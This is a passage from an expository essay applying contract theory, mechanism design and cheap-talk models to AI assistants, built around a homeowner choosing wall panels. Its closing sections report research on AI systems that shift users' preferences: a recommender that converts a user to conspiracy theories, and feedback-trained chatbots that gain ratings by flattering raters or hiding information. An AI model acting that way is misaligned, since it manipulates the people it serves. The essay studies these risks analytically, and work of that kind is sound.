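She can offer a bonus of 0.1 if she is satisfied with the room. When she wants plain walls, the assistant then gets 0.3 whether or not it provides them, and by the usual convention it breaks the tie in her favor. She always gets the right room and is left with 0.8 after the conversation and the bonus. The bonus would not work without the conversation, because the assistant would install panels as the likelier meaning, and she would be satisfied and pay the bonus only six times in ten.

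| Her expected payoff | No bonus | Bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Full conversation | 0.5 | 0.8 |

With these numbers, she is worse off if she only talks or only pays, and better off if she does both. The assistant's expected payoff after a full conversation also rises, from 0.42 to 0.48. The panel manufacturer loses its sale in four out of ten homes.

She can do slightly better by agreeing on the payment after the conversation. If she turns out to want panels, she need not offer anything, and if she wants plain walls, she can offer 0.1 for a plain finish. Her expected payoff is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86. The conversation has given her and the assistant a term they can put in a contract.

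How well the bonus works also depends on who decides whether she is satisfied. If she decides, she can save 0.1 by complaining about a room she likes, and an assistant that foresees this will install panels. One remedy is for her to pay the 0.1 to a charity if she complains, so that a false complaint saves her nothing. But once she has complained, she and the assistant would both do better to split the money than to give it away.

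Suppose they leave the decision to an outside judge instead, and the contract promises the bonus for a "quiet" room. She and the assistant had settled what "quiet" meant, but the judge did not hear their conversation. If the judge takes the word to mean acoustically quiet, the assistant earns the bonus by installing panels, whatever she meant. She then gets 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.4, which is worse than having no contract.

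Even a fairly reliable judge makes incentives more expensive. Imagine one who takes the word in her sense with probability q and in the other sense otherwise. When she wants plain walls, the assistant prefers to install them if

0.2 + qb ≥ 0.3 + (1 − q)b, which means b ≥ 0.1 / (2q − 1).

If q is 0.75, the bonus has to be 0.2. She pays it three times in four, so she ends up with 0.75 instead of 0.8. If the judge is no better than a coin toss, no bonus will work.

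She could avoid the word and pay for a lower reading on a sound meter. The judge would have nothing to interpret, but Holmström and Milgrom's result would apply. An assistant paid for each decibel of reduction would have no reason to care how the walls looked.

She may also not know whether the assistant earns a commission, which is a case of hidden information. An assistant without a commission would give her 0.9 after a conversation, so a bonus to it is wasted. If h is the probability that the assistant earns a commission, she can expect 0.9 − 0.4h without the bonus and 0.8 with it, so she should offer the bonus when h is above 0.25. She can't find out by asking, because if she pays the bonus only to assistants that admit to a commission, one without a commission will claim to have one.

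### Rules that make honest reports worthwhile

Mechanism design is the search for rules under which self-interested players reveal what the designer needs to know. A mechanism consists of the messages each player may send and a rule that turns those messages into a decision and payments. Each player alone knows her type, but the possible types and their probabilities are common knowledge.

Three households want an installer's only free day. It is worth £90 to Ana, £60 to Ben and £40 to Cara. In a second-price auction, they submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If everyone bids their true value, Ana wins, pays £60 and gains £30. She would pay the same if she bid £70, and she would lose the day if she bid £50. Ben could win by bidding £95, but he would then pay £90 for a day worth £60 to him. A bidder's bid affects whether she wins but not what she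 pays if she does, so she cannot gain by misstating her value.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this to other decisions. The designer chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each player the amount by which her presence reduces the value to everyone else:

payment by i = (others' total value if i were absent) − (others' total value from the chosen outcome).

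Without Ana, Ben would get the day, which is worth £60 to him. When she takes part, the others get nothing, so she pays £60 − £0 = £60. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) builds on the classical result that honest reporting is a player's best strategy under VCG.

The revelation principle explains why designers can concentrate on mechanisms that ask for honest reports. In an equilibrium of any mechanism, each type of player follows some strategy. A designer could add an intermediary who asks each player for her type and then carries out that type's strategy for her. If a player could gain by lying to the intermediary, she could also have gained in the original mechanism by copying another type's strategy, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. Therefore, whatever a mechanism can achieve in equilibrium, some mechanism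 with honest reports can achieve too. In a first-price auction, for example, people bid less than their true value, but an intermediary could ask for their true value and submit the lower bid for them.

In a mechanism, the rule gives each message its meaning by attaching consequences to it. Ana's "£90" means that she will take the day at any price up to £90, because the auctioneer treats it that way. Suppose the homeowner gets panels if she ticks a box marked "quiet" and a plain finish if she ticks one marked "plain". If the designer swapped the labels, or used red and blue cards instead, a homeowner who knew the rule would still get the room she wanted. The cards were a problem in the assistance game because nobody had announced a code, whereas a mechanism designer announces one and makes it binding. Messages to which no rule attaches consequences are cheap talk.

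A homeowner who doesn't know the rule may tick "quiet" when she wants plain walls. The theory assumes that players understand the rule, so it has no separate category for her mistake. The form also has no box for a homeowner who wants the desk taken away. That homeowner would tick whichever box led to the less bad room, and the designer would count her answer as an equilibrium report from a type on the list.

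Contract theory and mechanism design also assume that each player starts with settled preferences. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that language models violate this assumption, because their preferences can vary with the prompt. It proves that for any payments a VCG mechanism uses, some assignment of prompts makes a model better off misreporting. If a bidding agent values the installer's day at £90 under one prompt and £50 under another, it is unclear which bid would be honest. The agent's operator could fix a single prompt for the whole auction, but whoever wrote the prompt would then determine the value.

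### Can a contract cover what nobody can describe?

The contracts described so far list the possible outcomes in advance. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that this is often unnecessary. Other economists had attributed gaps in contracts to people's inability to foresee or describe everything that might happen, but their models assumed that these people could calculate what they stood to gain from a deal. Maskin and Tirole replied that, in that case, people can write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later, using what the two economists call a deciphering key to connect the payoffs to the details.

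A simple version would suit the homeowner. She knows that the right room will be worth 1 to her, even if she cannot describe it. They agree that the assistant will propose a room and she will pay 1 if she accepts it and nothing if she refuses. An upfront payment from the assistant can divide the gain between them. The assistant no longer has a reason to offer her panels she doesn't want, since she would refuse them and it would lose both the price and the commission. If it thinks of taking away the desk, it can propose that, even though the contract doesn't mention the desk or "quiet".

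Harder cases need a way to check claims about payoffs. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) gives an example in which a seller does research that makes a product more valuable to the buyer, and the buyer invests in a component that makes the product cheaper to produce. A court cannot observe the investments or the resulting value and cost, but both parties know the value and cost by the time they trade. The buyer announces the value v, the seller announces the cost c, and the price is v + c plus a constant. The seller therefore receives the full benefit of any increase in value, and the buyer receives the full benefit of any reduction in cost, so both invest the right amount.

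The buyer announces the product's value and is tempted to understate it, so the seller may challenge the announcement. Suppose the true value is 10 and the buyer says 6. The buyer first pays the seller a fine, and the seller then offers a choice between no trade and the product at a price of 8. Someone who valued it at 6 would choose no trade, but this buyer takes the product, which exposes the lie. If the buyer chooses no trade, the challenge fails and the seller pays twice the fine to a third party. With large enough fines, both sides tell the truth and nobody issues a challenge. The parties can do as well as if they had described the product beforehand, a result known as the irrelevance theorem.

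Maskin and Tirole identified an important exception to their own result. Suppose a worker's widget turns out blue if he worked hard and red if he didn't, and nobody cares about the colour. If the parties can foresee the colours, the contract can make his pay depend on them, in line with the informativeness principle. If they can't, no later challenge can make his pay depend on the colour, because challenges work by offering people choices, and someone who doesn't care about the colour will choose the same way whether the widget is blue or red. In models of moral hazard, therefore, the parties must be able to describe performance measures in advance, and this is the case that matters most for the assistant's effort.

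The theorem also assumes that the parties learn the same facts before they trade. Later work relaxed this assumption but still required them to have the same information when they sign. The homeowner knows from the start whether she wants silence or plain walls, but the assistant doesn't. It can offer her rooms until she accepts one, but the theorem doesn't determine how many offers this will take or what the search will cost.

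Other economists questioned whether the parties would stick to the mechanism. The fine for a failed challenge has to go to a third party, because a buyer who received it could profit by making valid challenges fail. But just before the fine is due, the buyer and seller would rather split the money between themselves, as the homeowner and the assistant would with the charity's money. In *Complexity and Renegotiation*, Segal (1999) studied a case in which only one of n possible trades will turn out to be worthwhile and the parties cannot rule out renegotiation. As n grows, the best long-term contract becomes no better than waiting to contract until the right trade is known. In *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, Hart and Moore (1999) responded to Maskin and Tirole with a model in which contracts really are incomplete.

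Maskin answered that these models assume risk-neutral parties. If the seller dislikes risk, the penalty for a failed challenge can be a gamble in which he is equally likely to pay the buyer a large sum or receive the same sum from him. The gamble hurts the seller without giving the buyer anything on average. This works in theory, but the less the seller minds risk, the larger the gamble has to be, and a firm that fits out thousands of bedrooms would hardly mind a moderate gamble on one of them.

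A different objection concerns common knowledge. In *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) proved that arbitrarily small departures from common knowledge are enough to stop the mechanism that inspired Maskin's from producing even approximately truthful reports. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) argues that they allowed too many kinds of departure, since each player typically knows her own preferences better than anyone else does. Restricting the departures in this way is reasonable for the homeowner, but the assistant may still be wrong about her preferences.

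Parties may also be unable to write the contract even when they can calculate their payoffs. In *Undescribable Events*, rational people understand an event and its probability, but every description they could put in a contract leaves exceptions. In the extreme case, the exceptions are so pervasive that the parties write no contract. Maskin acknowledged that it might be too much to expect people to foresee their payoffs.

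The irrelevance theorem weakens the claim that contracts need a shared description of every outcome. The homeowner can refuse a room on sight without defining the one she wants. But she and the assistant still need a shared understanding of the procedure, including what counts as a proposal, an acceptance or a challenge. A court must also be able to tell afterwards whether a proposed action is feasible.

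### What stands in for a wage

To apply this theory to AI, one first has to decide whether the agent is the company that provides the AI system or the system itself, because the terms mean different things in each case.

| Term | The provider as agent | The AI system as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Which model to run and how much computing to spend | How long to reason and what to check |
| Wage | Fees | Computing budget, permissions or continued use |
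| Outside option | Other customers for the same computing time | None, unless its designer lets it decline |
| Liability | Refunds, damages and fines | Loss of permissions, or replacement |

The theory fits providers well. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the agent secretly chooses a model and a number of tokens (the units of text a language model processes), and the user pays according to the quality of the output. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) point out that today's prices create moral hazard, since per-token pricing rewards providers for wordy output and flat subscriptions reward them for saving on computing. They recommend paying for results instead.

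*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) illustrates this with an experiment. A provider could answer requests with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o, and the user wanted GPT-4o, the best of these now dated models. The length of an answer, which the user can see for free, gives some evidence about which model wrote it. Comparing the answer with one from another advanced model gives better evidence but costs money. Under the best contract, the user paid $0.03 for a long answer without checking it, but checked short answers and paid $0.47 for each one that compared well. The user did 14% better than with the next-best contract, which relied on length alone.

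The contract applies the informativeness principle, since the user pays for length only as evidence of which model wrote the answer. But in the experiment, the provider could choose only which model to use. A real provider could also tell a cheap model to write long answers, and the contract did not account for that.

*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) used data on how Anthropic's Claude models performed on 50 software tasks. A contract designed to make the provider prefer Sonnet 4.5 to the older Sonnet 3.7 also made the provider prefer it to every other Claude model in the data. This is encouraging because a user may not know every cheaper model a provider could substitute.

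Most of this work assumes limited liability, which means that payments to the agent are never negative. Modellers need not assume this for a provider, because a company can owe a refund or damages. The user may then not have to leave the provider the extra 0.25 that the contractor kept.

The theory fits AI systems themselves less well. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen propose treating an AI agent as if it maximised the payment it receives minus the cost of its work, but acknowledge that this partly conflates the agent with its provider. As preliminary evidence, they cite a drop in how well Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, performed on complex tasks. The tool's creator attributed the drop to letting the model decide how long to think and setting its default effort to medium. Anthropic made both changes, so the episode is better evidence about the provider's incentives than about the model's.

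An AI system may encounter a payment only as text. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes a simulated labour market in which AI agents bid for work. Some agents received their full bid regardless of what they delivered, while others received an amount proportional to their performance. The system prompt specified which contract applied to each agent.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, argues that a real incentive must be under the operator's control, depend on verified results, and affect what the agent can do or gain. For an AI agent, this could be a larger computing budget, wider permissions or a longer period of service. To test whether describing incentives in a prompt makes a difference, Su ran 240 trials on 60 tasks such as scheduling and planning. In half of them, the prompt said that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on success. With the model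 and budget fixed, the success rate was 86.7% with this text and 90.0% without it, and there was no statistically detectable effect overall.

A policy of allocating more resources to valuable tasks raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60% to 100%. But the policy also gave those tasks a stronger model, a larger thinking budget, and a second try with feedback after any failed attempt. These changes are enough to explain the improvement without assuming that the agent was working for a reward. In a separate simulation, Su programmed the agents to respond to incentives, but changing the size of the bonus still had no detectable effect on the return per unit of cost, while changing the agent's permissions had a large effect.

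If an AI system does respond to incentives, the designer also needs to know what it believes. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies a principal and an agent who have different models of how actions lead to results. A contract is incentive compatible only if the action the principal wants is best according to the agent's model. Suppose the contractor believed that care would raise his chance of success only from 0.5 to 0.7. The incentive constraint would become 0.2b ≥ 0.2, so he would take care only for a bonus of at least 1, and a bonus of 0.5 would have no effect. The agent in the paper also has an outside option, because it can stop at any step with no further pay or cost. Many AI systems cannot choose to stop, so the participation constraint has no counterpart for them.

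Training reward is the closest thing to a wage that most AI systems receive. But a bonus motivates a contractor because he already wants money before he sees the contract, whereas training reward helps to form what the system goes on to pursue.

### People who train the model for their own ends

Strategic behaviour can also come from the people who supply the reward, such as the labellers who compare a model's responses in reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that labellers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, so the way a developer collects feedback is itself a mechanism.

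Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied labellers who misreport their preferences to steer the model. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. They showed that two recent methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. Under one, a single strategic labeller can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, a labeller who strongly disagrees with the rest gains a large influence over the result by exaggerating a preference about a feature that matters to nobody.

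Preventing manipulation can reduce total welfare. With k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare in the worst case, so ten labellers might get a tenth of what they could have had. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow the same labeller or always choose between the same two options. That labeller may want what everyone else dislikes, and those two options may be worthless to every labeller.

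The limit applies to the worst case, and Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by making extra assumptions about the options open to the model. Their method estimates each labeller's preferences, allows for uncertainty in the estimates, and takes the median on each feature. Suppose three labellers want answers of 2, 5 and 9 paragraphs. The median is 5, and stays there if the third labeller claims to want 20. The average would rise from about 5.3 to 9, the length she actually wants. The method is approximately strategyproof, and its results approach the best possible with enough labellers and comparisons. Unlike methods based on VCG, it doesn't require payments to labellers, which Kleine Buening and colleagues consider impractical in many settings.

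The method assumes that each labeller's preferences are a weighted sum of features the developer already knows. Labellers can lie about the weights, but the features are fixed in advance, like the homeowner's two boxes. A labeller who cares about something outside those features cannot report it, however well the rule rewards honesty.

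## When interests partly conflict, how much can words convey?

Most of what a person and an assistant tell each other is cheap talk, because no rule binds them to it. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review, lists three properties of such messages: sending them doesn't lower the sender's payoff, they don't commit the sender to anything, and they have no built-in link to what the sender does, so the sender can lie. Whether they convey anything depends on what the sender wants the listener to do.

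### Arbitrary signals and common interest

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis studied the case where interests align fully. In a Lewis signalling game, a sender sees the state of the world and picks a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and picks an act. Both get the same payoff, and the signals have no prior meaning. The homeowner with her red and blue cards is playing this game. Red can come to mean silence or plain walls, and either code works. This fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's remark that most accounts treat conventions as "up to us".

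Each code is an equilibrium, but so is having no code. Suppose she picks a card at random and the assistant installs panels whatever the card is. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, because the assistant ignores the cards and random cards carry no information. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, points out that every cheap-talk game with an equilibrium has a babbling one, even when the players' interests are identical.

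Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, varied the degree of common interest between players in a model where signalling evolves. The degree of common interest strongly predicted how much information passed between them, although in rare cases a lot passed with almost no common interest.

### The finest vocabulary a bias allows

Now the assistant has the information and the homeowner decides. The assistant has measured the street noise and knows what share of the wall, ω, she should cover with panels. Before the measurement, every share from 0 to 1 was equally likely. She chooses a share a and loses (a − ω)². The assistant earns a commission, so it would like her to cover slightly more than ω, and it loses (a − ω − b)². Both know the bias, b. This is the standard example of the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982).

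An assistant that only wanted to sell as many panels as possible could tell her nothing about the room, because it would use the same words, whichever sold the most panels, however noisy the room was. In Crawford and Sobel's model, interests partly overlap because both sides want more panels in a noisier room.

She still can't rely on exact reports. Suppose b is 0.05 and she believes whatever number she hears. An assistant that has found 0.40 will say 0.45. If she learns to subtract 0.05, it will say 0.50. However much she discounts a precise number, the assistant still has a reason to inflate it.

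Vague reports can survive. Suppose the assistant reveals only which of several intervals contains ω. Her best choice is then the midpoint of that interval. Let x, y and z be three neighbouring boundaries. An assistant that has found exactly y must be indifferent between the two messages on either side, or assistants close to y would switch. Because the loss is symmetric, indifference means that its ideal share, y + b, lies halfway between the two midpoints:

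y + b = ½ [ (x + y)/2 + (y + z)/2 ], which gives z − y = (y − x) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ, they fill the range from 0 to 1 when

Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

The length of the first interval, ℓ, must be positive, so 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1. When b is 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so at most three messages are possible. With three messages, ℓ is 0.4/3, or about 0.133.

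| The assistant's message | Share it has found | Share she covers |
|---|---|---|
| "Hardly any" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Some" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| "Most of it" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

An assistant that has found 0.40 wants her to cover 0.45. It would like to exaggerate slightly, but it has no message for that. "Some" leaves her 0.15 short of 0.45, while "most of it" takes her 0.28 past it, so the assistant truthfully says "some". The lowest message is the most precise, because an adviser that earns a commission on panels is easiest to believe when it recommends hardly any.

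The number of possible messages falls quickly as the conflict grows, from seven when b is 0.01 to four when b is 0.04 and two when b is 0.12. Two messages require 4b to be less than 1, so once b reaches 0.25, only babbling is possible. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this interval form for a much wider class of preferences. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the original proof, and the theorem still holds.

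Equilibria with fewer messages also exist, so we need a reason to expect the one with the most messages. Sobel describes a test that he developed with Ying Chen and Navin Kartik. An equilibrium passes if an assistant that has found 0 would not want to prove it. This assistant wants her to cover 0.05. She covers 0.5 under babbling and 0.2 with two messages, and in both cases it would rather prove the truth and have her cover nothing. With three messages she covers 0.067, which it prefers to 0, so only the three-message equilibrium passes.

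### A shared dictionary is not enough

The homeowner and the assistant both know what "cover 37% of the wall" means, and they could pass any teachback on the phrase. She therefore knows what the sentence would convey if the assistant were sincere, but she can't take it at face value, because their conflict of interest limits how fine a distinction she can believe.

Adding a word doesn't help either. Suppose the assistant coins a fourth phrase for shares above about 0.756. The assistants that would gain if she believed it are exactly those that have found such a share, so she seems to have good reason to believe it. But then "most of it" would come only from assistants between 0.467 and 0.756, and she would respond by covering about 0.61. An assistant that has found 0.45, and used to say "some", would now prefer to say "most of it", so the old boundaries would no longer hold. The economist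 Joseph Farrell proposed rejecting any equilibrium that a credible new phrase could upset in this way. Sobel notes that no equilibrium of this game would survive, and he agrees with Matthew Rabin that Farrell's test rules out too much.

The assistant is worse off because it lacks credibility. The table below gives average losses in squared percentage points of wall, with b still at 0.05.

| Arrangement | Her loss | The assistant's loss |
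|---|---|---|
| It reports exactly and she believes it | 0 | 25 |
| It decides for her | 24 | under 1 |
| Three messages | 159 | 184 |
| Babbling | 833 | 858 |

She and the assistant would both prefer exact, truthful reports to three vague messages, but the assistant can't commit to making them. She would also lose less by handing over the decision than by taking advice and deciding herself. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that delegation makes more outcomes possible because nobody has to persuade the listener to act. The comparison depends on the bias being small and known. If the bias b were above about 0.3, she would do better to ignore the assistant and cover half the wall than to delegate.

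She might also ask which of two products is better. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, a seller has two products and cares only about making a sale. The buyer's value for each product, and for buying nothing, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller can't credibly praise either product by itself, but he has no reason to lie about which is better. Telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains too. An assistant that earns the same commission on two brands of panel is in the same position. If one brand pays it more, the comparison is no longer credible.

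### People reveal more than they should

In the laboratory, people partly follow this theory. Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, showed a sender a number from 1 to 5. The sender reported a number to a receiver, truthfully or not, and the receiver then chose a number. Receivers earned most by matching the true number, and senders earned most when the receiver's choice exceeded the true number by a set amount, the bias, which was 0, 1 or 2. At a bias of 2, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages and choices are unrelated to the true number, but in the experiment both correlated with it at around 0.3.

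Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated the experiment in Taiwan, where 118 students played that game and a simpler one.

| Bias | Predicted correlation with the true number | Observed, messages | Observed, receivers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

As predicted, communication got worse as the conflict grew. The excess honesty appeared only at the highest bias. At a bias of 1, receivers got less from the messages than the theory allowed.

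Both teams explain the excess by supposing that people start from the truth and reason only a few steps. The simplest sender reports the true number. The next assumes that the receiver will believe him and adds the bias. The one after that assumes that the receiver will discount the message and adds more. Eye-tracking supports this account, since senders looked about five times as long at the payoffs for the true number as at those for each other number, even though the receiver had to consider them all. When Hsieh and Wang cut the game to three numbers, the correlation between truth and message under babbling conditions fell to 0.24. This suggests that some of the honesty came from the difficulty of the game, and a more capable sender might not show it.

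Senders might also exaggerate because numbers don't let them be vague. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, tested this with 74 people, some of whom could send free text. Free text moved play further from equilibrium. Pooled across a moderate and a severe conflict of interest, the correlation between the truth and the receiver's choice was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers. Senders received most of the extra earnings from free text.

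### What trained agents and language models do

Researchers have also varied the interests of artificial agents that start without a language. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of agents to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew only how much it valued each item itself. Agents rewarded for their own share got 77% of the best joint reward with no communication and 75% when they could exchange arbitrary symbols. When they could also exchange binding proposals, they got 87%. Agents rewarded for the joint total got 95% without communication and 99% with symbols.

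Crawford and Sobel's model allows some communication when interests partly conflict, with three distinct messages possible at a bias of 0.05. Cao and colleagues nevertheless took it to predict no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount, and they concluded that language needs cooperation to emerge. In 2021, Noukhovitch and colleagues reported that selfish agents learned to communicate when their interests overlapped more than they conflicted. Full conflict has received little attention, and the survey *Emergent Language* (2024) found only one study of it.

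*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models in the assistant's position and collected 39,569 messages. The models mostly reported the true state plus their own bias. Excluding one model that often broke the required format, their messages scored 0.96 at a bias of 0.01 and 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, on a scale where 1 is full disclosure. The most informative equilibrium would have scored 0.53 and 0.18 at those biases. Telling the models to maximise their payoff made almost no difference.

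This is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks. The receiver was a statistical program, fitted to the messages, that could subtract a constant exaggeration, so vagueness would only have hurt the sender, as Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the models could also send vaguer messages. When told how many intervals the equilibrium had, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20–99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did. It is still unknown how the models would behave towards a person who adjusts to them, where vagueness might help the sender.

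*Information Bargaining* (2025) studied a related game in which the sender commits to a disclosure policy before learning the facts. Only two of five models matched the theoretical results well enough for the researchers to use them, and both were reasoning models. A firm could similarly commit by fixing in advance what its assistant must disclose, but the homeowner would need some way to verify the commitment.

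### Teachback as a message

A participant with a stake in the outcome can choose an explanation, like any other message, for its effect. If, as before, the assistant wants to sell as many panels as possible, its account of how noisy the bedroom is conveys nothing. Suppose it also has a sound meter whose reading it can show or hide but not forge. In the noisiest possible room, it will show the reading. The homeowner can then infer that a hidden reading is lower than that, so an assistant in the next noisiest room will show its reading too. The same reasoning applies to each quieter room in turn, until the homeowner can infer from a hidden reading that the room is silent. Sobel attributes this result to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. The homeowner learns exactly how noisy the room is despite the conflict of interest, provided she knows that the assistant took a reading.

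*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places such verifiable disclosure at one end of a continuum, cheap talk at the other, and communication with lying costs in between. Pask's working models belong near the verifiable end. When participant B cuts the cylinder, the cut is a circle or an ellipse regardless of what B wants A to believe. The homeowner can test an explanation of how panels absorb traffic noise by hanging up a sample and listening, but she can't test "most people regret a plain finish" or "I compared both options fairly" this way. Those claims remain cheap talk even if the assistant states them fluently in a teachback. Even a working model demonstrates only the process it runs, and the assistant may have chosen the sample and the wall.

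The protection also works in only one direction. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove by playing that she is at least as good as her performance, but not that she is no better, since she might be playing badly on purpose. Likewise, an assistant that passes a strict teachback has shown that it understands "quiet", but one that fails may have failed on purpose.

She can't check a stated intention by running it. An assistant would promise to install the plain finish whether or not it had a commission, because it would want the job either way. The promise is equally likely in both cases, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change her estimate of the chance of a commission.

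Talk about intentions can still change behaviour. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four small open-weight models in repeated games, with and without a non-binding one-sentence message from each player before every round. With messages, the models changed their action between rounds 18.9% of the time instead of 63.8%, and they earned higher average payoffs in every game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. But without messages, two of the models had changed their action more than 90% of the time, even in games where one action was always better. The messages may therefore have reduced this odd switching rather than made promises credible. The players also had no private information to reveal.

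### Nothing new to learn

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the homeowner knows all the possible states before the assistant speaks. She is unsure where her room falls between 0 and 1, and a message can only narrow that range. An unfamiliar phrase either goes unused or becomes another name for part of the range.

Suppose the assistant instead tells her about flutter echo, the rapid ringing that follows a clap between bare parallel walls. She claps, hears it, and decides she wants a bookcase. Her new objective isn't a point on the line, so the model can't represent what she learned. Pask's theory can describe how she acquired the concept, but not whether an assistant that earns nothing on bookcases would have mentioned the echo.

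## Objectives that change during the interaction

The homeowner who learned about flutter echo left the conversation wanting a bookcase. Conversation theory treats such a change in objective as an ordinary result. The formal models don't allow for it, because they fix each player's objective before play begins.

The traditions differ most in how they treat objectives that change during the interaction. Modellers have good reason to hold objectives fixed, since they need a fixed standard to judge whether one outcome is better than another. If the assistant's actions also change what the homeowner wants, each of two plans can be the best one according to the preferences it produces.

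### Serving a goal or shifting it

Suppose the homeowner wants a plain bedroom and the assistant knows it. The assistant earns no commission, and its payoff is the same as hers. Her old walls are uneven, so a plain finish would be worth only 0.7 a year to her. Panels would be worth nothing to her in the first year, but living with them would make her care about silence, and from the second year on she would value them at 1 a year.

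Nobody has misunderstood anything, and the two have no conflict of interest. The assistant can serve her goal, or it can shift her to a goal that is easier to serve. Over ten years, the two plans compare as follows:

| Standard | Plain finish | Panels | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: judge every year by what she wants at the start | 7 | 0 | Plain finish |
| Final: judge every year by what she wants at the end | 7 | 10 | Panels |
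| Moment by moment: judge each year by what she wants that year | 7 | 9 | Panels |
| Reflectively endorsed: judge every year by what she would want after informed, unpressured thought | 7 or 0 | 0 or 10 | Depends on where reflection would lead her |

A common payoff doesn't settle the matter, since the assistant shares her payoff under every one of these standards.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave this problem a formal language. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process describes decisions made step by step, with the person's θ as something that can change along the way. The chance of each next state and next θ is

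T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ),

so an action a can affect the person as well as the world. Over n steps, the first three standards differ only in which θ they put into the sum of rewards:

Initial: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀)  
Moment by moment: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)  
Final: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₙ)

Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every θ the person could come to have. The bedroom problem is ambiguous in this sense. They also assume that the designer knows all of the person's possible preferences and how each action would change them. The questions an assistant asks in an assistance game would therefore not remove the ambiguity, because it doesn't come from a lack of information.

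### What each standard would permit

Evaluating each moment by the preferences a person has at that time lets them judge their own experience, but it can also reward a system for changing those preferences. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first exposure is worth −100 by his original preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at +100. If the interaction lasts at least three steps, the system scores higher by converting him.

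They prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences, where a change from the first to the second can't be reversed. If the best long-run average reward is higher with the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change. In the bedroom example, the average is 1 with the change and 0.7 without it. Over n years, panels yield a total reward of n − 1 and the plain finish yields 0.7n, so an assistant that plans three years ahead installs the plain finish, while one that plans four years ahead installs panels.

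Shorter planning is a possible remedy, but it can create other problems, and no planning horizon is safe in general. For example, clickbait raises a reader's reward now but lowers her trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further won't.

The final standard is even more permissive, because it ignores what the person wanted earlier. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well. An assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to keep to her diet. She would then eat badly but feel content. Carroll and colleagues think that reinforcement learning from human feedback, as developers commonly apply it to chatbots, comes close to this standard, since people rate a response after reading it. A model can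 therefore get higher ratings by flattering the rater or hiding something from her.

Judging by initial preferences would protect Bob and Alice, but it creates other problems. Suppose the homeowner finds out in the second year that traffic noise, which she had never thought about, was keeping her awake. An assistant bound to her initial preferences would keep giving her plain walls. Likewise, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one and pull him back if he begins to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

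Using a person's initial objectives as the standard does not prevent influence either. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into writing. Once he is a poet, he hates it and values each further step of that life at −10. The assistant still encourages him, because it is serving his initial ambition.

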